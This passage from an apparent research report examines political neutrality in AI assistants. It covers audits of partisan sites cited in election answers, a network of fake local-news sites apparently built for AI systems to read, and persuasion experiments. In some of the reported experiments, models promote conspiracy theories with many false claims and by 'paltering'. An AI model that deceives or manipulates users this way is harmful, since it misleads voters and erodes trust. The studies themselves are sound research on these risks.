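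The falsehood rate had fallen somewhat by early 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put it at just over 28 per cent for 11 assistants, still well above the August 2024 rate. NewsGuard left the rate out of its public summary of the next audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026).

All these prompts concern claims that are provably false, so the trade-off applies only to refusals on matters of fact.

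### What a refused user finds instead

A refusal looks better or worse depending on where the user goes next. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard compared some of the alternatives. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December. They put the 30 questions to six assistants with web access and to four search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. They also collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo display above their results.

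One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when Russia had shelled it. All six assistants rejected the premise. Across the whole test, they debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR's standard was demanding, as an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

NPR compared the assistants with search engines by counting only complete failures to challenge a narrative, and the assistants failed less often. This test was lenient on the search engines, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. One good link was enough to pass, even if it came ninth and many users would never have opened it.

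The AI summaries did worse than both the assistants and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half. A user whom an assistant declines to answer may therefore go to a search engine and read an AI summary that is less reliable, on average, than the answer the assistant could have given.

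These results suggest that a refusal on a factual claim usually leaves the user worse off, at least in English. They are more favourable to assistants than NewsGuard's own audits, but NPR's test was probably easier because it included no malicious prompts and some of the narratives were seven months old, which had given fact-checkers time to publish on them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many answers NPR had marked as failures contained useful context and links.

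Some of the imperfect answers included caveats that may have achieved little. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that caveats are better than nothing but doubted that one placed after so much disinformation would help.

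### Sites posing as local news

State propaganda is an easier test than election material in one respect, because its claims are false and fact-checkers have usually said so, while election material can mislead just by leaving facts out. Many American political groups now run websites that look like local newspapers. These are often called "pink slime" sites. In 2024 NewsGuard counted at least 1,265 of them, slightly more than the 1,213 local newspapers with websites that Northwestern University had counted the year before.

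NewsGuard tested seven assistants on election questions involving 12 of these sites, six on each side of politics. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2 per cent) cited at least one of the sites. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source the assistant named in the text.

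ChatGPT cited such a site in 17 of its 24 answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. With so few answers, only the largest differences are meaningful. Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. The gap may not reflect a bias in the assistants, since the progressive networks had published far more during the period.

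Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media was behind the Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the Alaska Navigator. A voter who saw either name in an answer would have had no reason to suspect partisan backing. NewsGuard's analysts wrote in Politico that voters were getting partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries," as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

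The 48 per cent figure probably overstates how often ordinary election questions lead to these sites, because NewsGuard chose its questions with the sites in mind. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Nobody has independently repeated the audit. But the choice of questions does not easily explain the missing labels, because an assistant that cited a partisan site could have disclosed the site's owner whatever the user had asked.

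NPR found a similar problem in October without NewsGuard's involvement. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes how NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. In 19 of its 37 answers, ChatGPT cited a network of sites promoting mostly Democratic candidates. One question asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, as having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

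ChatGPT didn't endorse McCann, and its statement may even have been true. It ranked the candidates by how much detail it could find, and whoever built the Beacon had produced that detail. This seemingly neutral criterion therefore favored the side that had published more. A rule against taking positions would not have prevented this.

The network's operator seems to have designed it for AI systems to read. Bot Mutiny reports that the security firm VisionHeight identified 37 related sites, all set up on 15 September and all but one registered within eight minutes. The sites explicitly allowed AI companies' software to read them, presented many articles as questions and answers, and carried a plain-text list of their articles for language models. NPR could not find out who ran them, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied any involvement.

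Questions about local races gave the sites their best chance of being cited. When NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited one of the network's sites, the Wolverine State Report, every time. Few other outlets write about such candidates, so the network appears to have deliberately filled a data void.

Gemini never cited the network. It declined to answer seven questions, but that explains only part of the difference from ChatGPT. If Gemini had cited the network as often as ChatGPT did, its other 30 answers would have included about 15 such citations. Neither the first page of Google's search results nor its AI Overviews included the sites. At least one site had appeared on the first page in early October, above the election reference site Ballotpedia, and Google said it had taken "swift action" after detecting a breach of its policies. Screening sources protected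 users on questions that Gemini still answered.

Google's products do sometimes cite partisan sites, as Gemini did in 10 of its 24 answers to NewsGuard. NPR also asked each question only once, and answers vary. But when it asked ChatGPT one question five more times, after OpenAI had responded to its findings, ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements." That aim is reasonable, but people need to know what a source is before they can judge it.

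Better sources often exist than the ones assistants use. CyberScoop describes a 2026 study in which assistants linked to a state election website in fewer than 40 per cent of their answers, and ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9 per cent of the time. Leaving out a minor candidate helps the two main parties even if the assistant describes both fairly. The company Forum AI asked four assistants more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 per cent of their election answers failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and source selection, and nearly 36 per cent contained at least one factual error.

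### Manipulation or missing information

The Michigan network published material for assistants to find, and the assistants did find it. It is less certain whether states can do the same on a large scale. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was flooding the web with falsehoods. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the campaign as aimed more at influencing AI answers than at persuading people directly. In NewsGuard's test, assistants repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

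Academic researchers who ran a small audit later that year doubted that the flooding was the main cause. They argued that a user gets Kremlin disinformation only by asking something very specific on a poorly covered topic, and only if the assistant's safeguards fail. Even then, most of the assistants they tested treated the claims critically. They concluded that gaps in reliable information were probably a bigger problem than manipulation, and warned that the people running Russian campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

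The two findings conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard measured how often assistants fail when someone asks about a claim the network has spread, while the academics also considered how rarely anyone asks. If, hypothetically, one question in a thousand concerned such a claim and assistants failed on a third of those, about one answer in 3,000 would repeat the falsehood. A high failure rate in an audit can therefore coexist with little exposure in ordinary use. Exposure could still rise sharply for a few days if a false story spread widely and people asked assistants whether it was true.

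Propaganda also has more effect on subjects that nobody else has covered than on subjects that every newspaper covers. According to NPR, Wack's research found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, and that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. The most useful response to a gap in coverage may therefore be to publish accurate information about the subject. That doesn't always work quickly. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles on them.

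A government that controls its country's media can shape most of what exists in a language, so it doesn't need to find a void. In a 2026 *Nature* study described by NPR, researchers at institutions including the University of Oregon and Purdue University asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and English. The answers were more favourable in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and they attribute it to the state's influence over the text that models learn from. Differences between languages could have other causes, such as what writers in each language choose to discuss, but a pattern across many countries makes state influence more plausible.

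This kind of influence is harder to detect than a citation, since it can come from training data even if the assistant never links to a state outlet. An assistant might give the government and its critics a paragraph each, but still state the government's case in more detail because its training data contained more of it.

Refusing to answer in such languages hasn't been a good substitute. For NewsGuard's 2025 *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues tested ten assistants in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses either contained a false claim or failed to answer. A false answer adds to the state propaganda these users may already have seen, and a refusal leaves it unchallenged.

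### Judging a source without taking a side

Assistants differ in how often they take positions, but abstaining has not kept partisan sources out of their answers. Claude took no position in 92 per cent of its answers on abortion in Timoneda's audit, yet half of its answers in NewsGuard's midterm test cited a partisan site. The two audits used different questions, and Claude's citations don't show that it repeated anything false. Still, the results show that a developer can train an assistant to withhold its own opinions without training it to notice opinions in its sources.

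An assistant can evaluate a source while remaining neutral about the election, and users can find the evaluation useful whatever their politics. It could tell a user that a Republican-aligned group runs the Alaska Navigator, or that all 16 stories in the Kalamazoo Beacon concern one candidate, without suggesting that either candidate deserves to lose. ChatGPT did something similar in NPR's test of state propaganda by noting that the figures for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

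Deciding whom to trust is more contentious than disclosing who owns a site. A developer could buy ratings from a company such as NewsGuard, but it would depend on that company's judgement, and users who distrusted the ratings would distrust the answers. It could instead favour established outlets, which would put small ones at some disadvantage. The Juneau Independent, a local news site, reported who was behind the Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator seven weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. A filter that dropped unfamiliar sites with similar names might have removed the Juneau Independent, the best source on the subject.

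## Experiments on conversations with assistants

Audits measure what assistants tell people, but not whether the answers change anyone's mind. To test that, researchers ask people for their views, have them talk with a language model that argues for one side, and then ask again. The results indicate how much influence a developer would gain if its assistant argued for one side, and how much a campaign could gain from its own chatbot.

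### How far one conversation moves people

In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known experiment on chatbots and candidate preference in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they asked Americans to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of them. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 people took part, and the chatbot had to stay respectful and factual and acknowledge the person's own views.

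Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that three rounds of messages moved people 2 to 3 points towards the candidate the chatbot supported, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They compare this with political advertising, which probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbots moved people who opposed the candidate more than people who already supported the candidate, and they were more persuasive when they discussed policies rather than personality.

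Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues tested about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American. Brewminate puts the average shift in those countries at about ten points. The effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This may be partly because Americans had been hearing about Trump and Harris for years, while few voters had a settled view on psychedelics. If so, a partisan chatbot would have the most influence on obscure questions, where partisan websites also face the least competition.

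*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, examined what makes such conversations persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The average persuasive conversation moved people's views 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 41 per cent more than a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

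Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to rely on facts and evidence. The effect was then 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model information about the user never added more than a point, although many people worry about personalised persuasion.

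Other experiments qualify these findings. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's model less persuasive.

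Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. About 81 per cent of all the models' claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to argue with facts. They estimated that a chatbot designed to be as persuasive as possible would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points, but nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling one model to fabricate information produced more falsehoods but didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

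A campaign could probably get much of this persuasive power without help from a large developer. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download, had it write at least 12 versions of each reply, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

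*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

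| Human persuader | Shift compared with a non-political chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

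The AI also increased charitable donations. People who talked with it about Save the Children gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on political attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. One conversation in January would therefore help a November campaign little, although one in the last week before the vote might help a lot. An assistant that someone consults every day could renew its influence, but these experiments did not test repeated conversations.

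Reach probably matters more than persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to achieve when people aren't paid to take part. A campaign's chatbot has to attract the users that a popular assistant already has. Even if partisan material moved people 13 points instead of the 5 in the worked example on abstention, ceded influence would be only about 0.26 points under the example's other assumptions. A popular assistant's reach also adds to the concern about who controls it if it takes positions.

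These figures probably overstate the effect of a calibrated stance, because the researchers had told the models to persuade people. No experiment described here measured the influence of an assistant that only states a view once, explains how sure it is and answers questions.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and had a chatbot respond to their reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth, and the effect was still there two months later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence, which suggests that evidence caused the drop in belief. These results raised hopes that accurate assistants would win arguments on the merits, because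 true claims usually have better evidence behind them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether false claims could do as well. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and how many of the model's claims were false when it promoted a theory.

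| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

With GPT-4o, the effects of promoting and debunking a theory did not differ significantly unless the model had to be truthful. Its standard safeguards made almost no difference, as it tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. People rated its arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against one. But debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for promotion.

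Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did comply, it still raised belief, mostly by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out their context, a tactic known as *paltering*. For example, governments have sometimes run secret experiments on their citizens, but that is no evidence that aircraft trails contain drugs.

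Unlike the other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against it instead. People it was supposed to convince ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Developers can therefore build a model that resists this use, although three of the four leading models in that experiment did not.

The false beliefs were also reversible. After talking with the unrestricted GPT-4o, participants had a second conversation that revealed the model had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Participants were cautious about spreading the theories. When Costello and colleagues asked them to write mock social media posts, debunking cut the share who would publicly support a theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it much less or not at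 all.

These results give reason to doubt that accurate assistants will win simply because their arguments are better. People can't check dozens of claims during a conversation. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied. Accuracy depends on whoever builds or deploys the model, and a campaign can choose a model with no rule requiring it to tell the truth.

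The correction results are more encouraging for assistants that people consult after they come across a false claim. An ordinary assistant would have a harder task than the model tested, which gave its correction immediately and knew which false claims to rebut. But it could still rebut the false claims that a user repeats, without supporting a party.

A rule requiring accuracy would have much less effect on contested questions of value, such as abortion, where both sides can make a long case from accurate facts.

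### Informing people without persuading them

An assistant that doesn't try to persuade people can still give them information, which is much of what they want from it. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports experiments led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 2,858 participants researched two of four political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements.

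Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. This held even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. The study measured knowledge, though, and a persuasive chatbot could leave people better informed while also pulling their opinions to one side.

The result somewhat weakens the case against abstention, because a user whose assistant refuses to answer may learn just as much from a careful web search. But the researchers had asked participants to search, and a user who gets a refusal might not bother.

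Other experiments found similar or slightly better results for chatbots. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly gave Americans ChatGPT, Google or no help with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide, and compared it with a digital version of the guide during the November 2024 referendums. Voters with BallotBot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. It also made information seem easier to get for the voters who knew least. A developer could offer that kind of help on a contested measure without recommending a vote.

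Fewer experiments have tested a balanced chatbot directly. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people online whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each person then talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot that gave arguments on both sides, opposed whatever they said, or agreed with it. Nine of the 29 people with the balanced chatbot changed their stated position, compared with 16 of the 27 whose chatbot opposed them and 9 of the 27 whose chatbot agreed. People trusted the opposing chatbot least.

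The study counted a move to "not sure" as a change and had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether balance itself led those nine people to change position. Participants then debated the subject with a research assistant who followed a script, disagreed with them and gradually worked towards consensus. This comes close to exposing people to persuasion after a neutral answer. But the researchers compared positions only before and after the chatbot, and the debate continued until both sides agreed, so the study can't show which chatbot left people better able to resist persuasion.

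### Warnings, trust and dependence

If partisans deploy chatbots, users might be able to protect themselves once they know they are talking with an AI system. The European Union has required providers to disclose this since August 2026. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested that kind of label on 1,500 British adults, who each talked with a chatbot that promoted a policy on behalf of a campaign.

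The chatbot moved people 12.6 points when they saw no label and 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI. Almost everyone had realised it was AI anyway. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. That disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.83 points, or about half, compared with the label alone. It also made people less accepting of the campaign's methods.

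A campaign has a reason not to disclose its instructions, so this protection would depend on enforcement. A more general warning may work nearly as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some read a short notice that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warnings roughly halved how much people's views changed, and also telling people which way the model would argue made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

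An assistant could give such a warning without taking a side, for example when a user mentions a conversation with a campaign's chatbot. It is unclear whether people would keep noticing a warning they saw every day, and these experiments don't show that warnings work better against misleading arguments than against sound ones. Knowing about an attempt to persuade also doesn't remove its effect. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

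An assistant can lose influence if people think it is biased, even when it is correcting errors. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people discussed misconceptions with a model. Those who received the stronger of two treatments suggesting that the model was biased rated it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A developer that let its assistant take sides on abortion might therefore make it less convincing on vaccines, which is a practical argument for staying neutral on contested values but firm on facts.

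Users may also trust AI less when a chatbot from their own party disagrees with them. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one party and agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them, everyone else trusted AI less afterwards. The drop was nearly twice as large when a chatbot from the user's own party disagreed as when one from the other party did. It was also larger when the other party's chatbot agreed with the user than when it disagreed.

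The comparison exaggerates how much trust an assistant loses by being candid, because its baseline was a chatbot that told people what they wanted to hear. The trust analysis was also exploratory, and ordinary assistants don't claim to belong to a party. But if users come to think an assistant is on their side, an honest answer that defies that expectation could make them trust it somewhat less. The conversations made people less hostile to the other party, although most of these effects had gone after a month.

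An assistant that keeps correcting falsehoods could also leave people dependent on it. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. Accuracy improved by 21 per cent with the AI's help, but by the fourth week, people's unaided accuracy after discussing items with the AI was 15.3 per cent lower than at the start. The size of the decline is uncertain because the sample was small and each person judged only four new items alone at a time. Still, the study found no sign that people had learned to spot falsehoods for themselves. An accurate assistant may therefore protect users from partisan claims only while they consult it.

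### The missing experiment

No known experiment randomly assigns people to a refusal, a balanced answer or a calibrated stance and then exposes them to partisan persuasion, which is the comparison that critics of neutrality need. The studies above compare opposing arguments, chatbots with search engines, or warnings with no warning. Schmid and Betsch's debates included no neutral reply to the science denier.

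An experiment could have four groups of people ask an assistant about a contested question. The assistant would refuse to answer the first group, give the second a balanced answer, summarise the weight of evidence for the third and take a calibrated stance with the fourth. A fifth group would talk with the assistant about something unrelated. Half of each group would then talk with a partisan chatbot or see a partisan advertisement. The researchers would measure everyone's views at the start, after the conversation with the assistant, after the partisan material and at least a month later.

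The experiments should cover a settled fact, a disputed fact and a conflict of values. On the settled fact, researchers could measure whether people moved closer to the truth. On the disputed fact, they could check whether people's confidence fitted the evidence. On the conflict of values, they could measure only how far each message shifted people's views, so they should randomise which side the assistant and the partisans took. Otherwise the assistant's stance might appear to protect people from partisan influence merely because it opposed the partisan message.

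Part of the critics' claim is that abstention sends people to partisan sources, which an experiment can't test if it assigns everyone's reading. Some participants should therefore be free to stop after the assistant's answer or choose what to read next from a selection that includes newspapers, official pages and campaign sites. Comparing their choices would show whether more people turn to partisan sources after a refusal than after the assistant takes a stance.

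*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of giving someone a certain kind of chatbot, but not the effect of what the two then discuss. A patient user and an angry one can have very different conversations with the same assistant. The effect of assignment is probably more useful to a developer choosing a policy, since the developer can set an assistant's rules but can't choose its users. Researchers would still have to read the transcripts, because a model told to abstain might give an opinion when pressed.

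The study would have to be large. Suppose that partisan material moves people 10 points after a refusal and 8 after a stance. Detecting that 2-point difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 3,000 people in each of four groups (refusal or stance, with or without the partisan material), if people varied as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Testing all five kinds of conversation would take ten groups, or about 30,000 people, for each type of question, plus the people who chose freely what to read. That would be expensive but feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people for their 2025 study.

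## Surveys: what users want, and whether they go elsewhere

Critics of neutrality assume that people who want an assistant to take a position, and don't get one, will look for it elsewhere, often from partisans. Whether they do probably depends on how much they mind not getting an answer and how easily they can find one elsewhere. Surveys show fairly clearly what people say they want, but there is much less evidence about what they do.

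### Ratings of slanted and neutral answers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a study of how Americans perceive AI models' answers to political questions. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed 10,007 people pairs of answers without naming the models. The participants made 180,126 judgements.

Respondents perceived most answers as left-leaning. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times as large as that of Google's, which respondents rated close to neutral. In a later round, with models released by late summer 2025, respondents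 perceived Grok as the furthest left, according to Free Systems.

On the death penalty, for example, an Alibaba model argued for abolition and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Participants rated that answer as left-leaning. A Google model that the researchers had told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that the states remained divided. Participants found answers from models told to be neutral less biased and better, and were more likely to say they would consider using those models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. Republicans' interest in using the models rose modestly.

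Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted toward their own side more highly than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. The neutral instruction is a better test, since the researchers used it to change the answers and then compared the ratings.

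A rating of a single answer is weak evidence of later behaviour. The participants hadn't chosen the questions, couldn't press for a verdict and had no rival assistant to switch to. They could also say they might use a model again without having to follow through. Still, if balanced answers repelled people as strongly as the critics' argument requires, the ratings should have shown some sign of it, and they suggest the opposite.

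### Approval from both sides

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked whether an answer leans. In their May 2026 study, Stray and colleagues asked whether people who disagree with each other both approve of it. They call the answer that does best by this standard the one with *maximum equal approval*, and they find it in four steps:

1. Ask each participant which side of the dispute they are on.
2. Have them read an answer and say how far they agree with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement scores 0, strong agreement scores 1, and the replies in between score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Average the scores within each side.
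3. Discard any answer if another one scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other.
4. From the remaining answers, choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides.

Suppose that supporters and opponents of rent control score two answers as follows.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for rent control | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sets out both cases | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

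Both answers pass the third step, because supporters prefer the first and opponents prefer the second. The balanced answer then ranks higher because its gap is smaller. A refusal that scored 0.45 with each side would have no gap, but the third step would eliminate it because both sides prefer the balanced answer. The measure therefore separates refusals from balanced answers, whereas a test for slant alone might treat them as equally neutral.

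Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans, each of whom rated one answer on each of four issues from a set of 20 that included abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily loaded. Five models answered them in their usual way, and GPT-5.4 also wrote a balanced answer and one for each side. The table gives the average scores across all the issues.

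| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

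The balanced answer came out best on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer won more than three. The balanced answer scored 0.68, a little below plain agreement with the statement, so people approved of it without much enthusiasm. But an answer that argued entirely for their own side scored only 0.06 higher. When the statement was "This AI response is fair", the balanced answer scored almost as high as the one-sided answer.

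Stray and colleagues treat this loss of approval as a measure of how tempted people would be to switch to a model that agrees with them. The loss was small on most issues and considerable on a few. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 per cent on moving police funding to social services. One participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers objected that "There are not two sides of this coin". If neutrality drives people away, it probably does so mainly on issues like abortion, where some people disapprove of any answer that includes the other side's view.

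However, participants in the study could not switch, and none of them compared a balanced answer with a partisan one on the same issue. An average can also hide a minority who would leave. The study did not test refusals, so its favorable findings about neutrality apply only to balanced answers.

### Where approval and truth come apart

The measure could reward false balance if developers applied it to a settled question. Suppose that an accurate answer about vaccines and autism scores 0.90 with people who reject the link and 0.20 with people who believe in it, while an answer that presents the link as an open question scores 0.50 and 0.45. Each answer outscores the other with one group, so both survive the third step. The misleading answer then wins because the gap between its two scores is 0.05, compared with 0.70 for the accurate answer.

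Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only questions of value. They also suspect that their measure would favour accuracy on factual disputes, because each side would mark down misleading arguments from the other, but they leave that for future research. This seems plausible for invented quotations or obvious omissions, but less convincing when one side sincerely believes something false, since that side may find the true statement misleading.

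Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) uses the example of a flat earth to argue that a position deserves representation only if it has many adherents or serious consequences for many people. The later study proposes a more exact rule. If an answer has room for three positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a third of the population gets one of them. Belief in "death panels" reached 41 per cent in one American poll in September 2009, so that claim could have qualified. A campaign that persuaded enough people of a falsehood could therefore get it into the assistant's answer, which is close to what critics of neutrality fear.

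Stray's reply to such worries is that factions a democracy shuts out may turn against it, and that leaving a widely held belief out of an answer won't make its holders disappear. That is a good reason for an assistant to describe the belief fairly and explain why people hold it, but it can do both without leaving readers unsure whether the belief is true.

Hall accepts that the ratings of slant have a similar limit. He told Harrison that what users find neutral may not be correct, and that an assistant that simply states the facts might seem biased to them. He and his co-authors planned to test this on questions where the facts are clear.

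### How many people use partisan assistants

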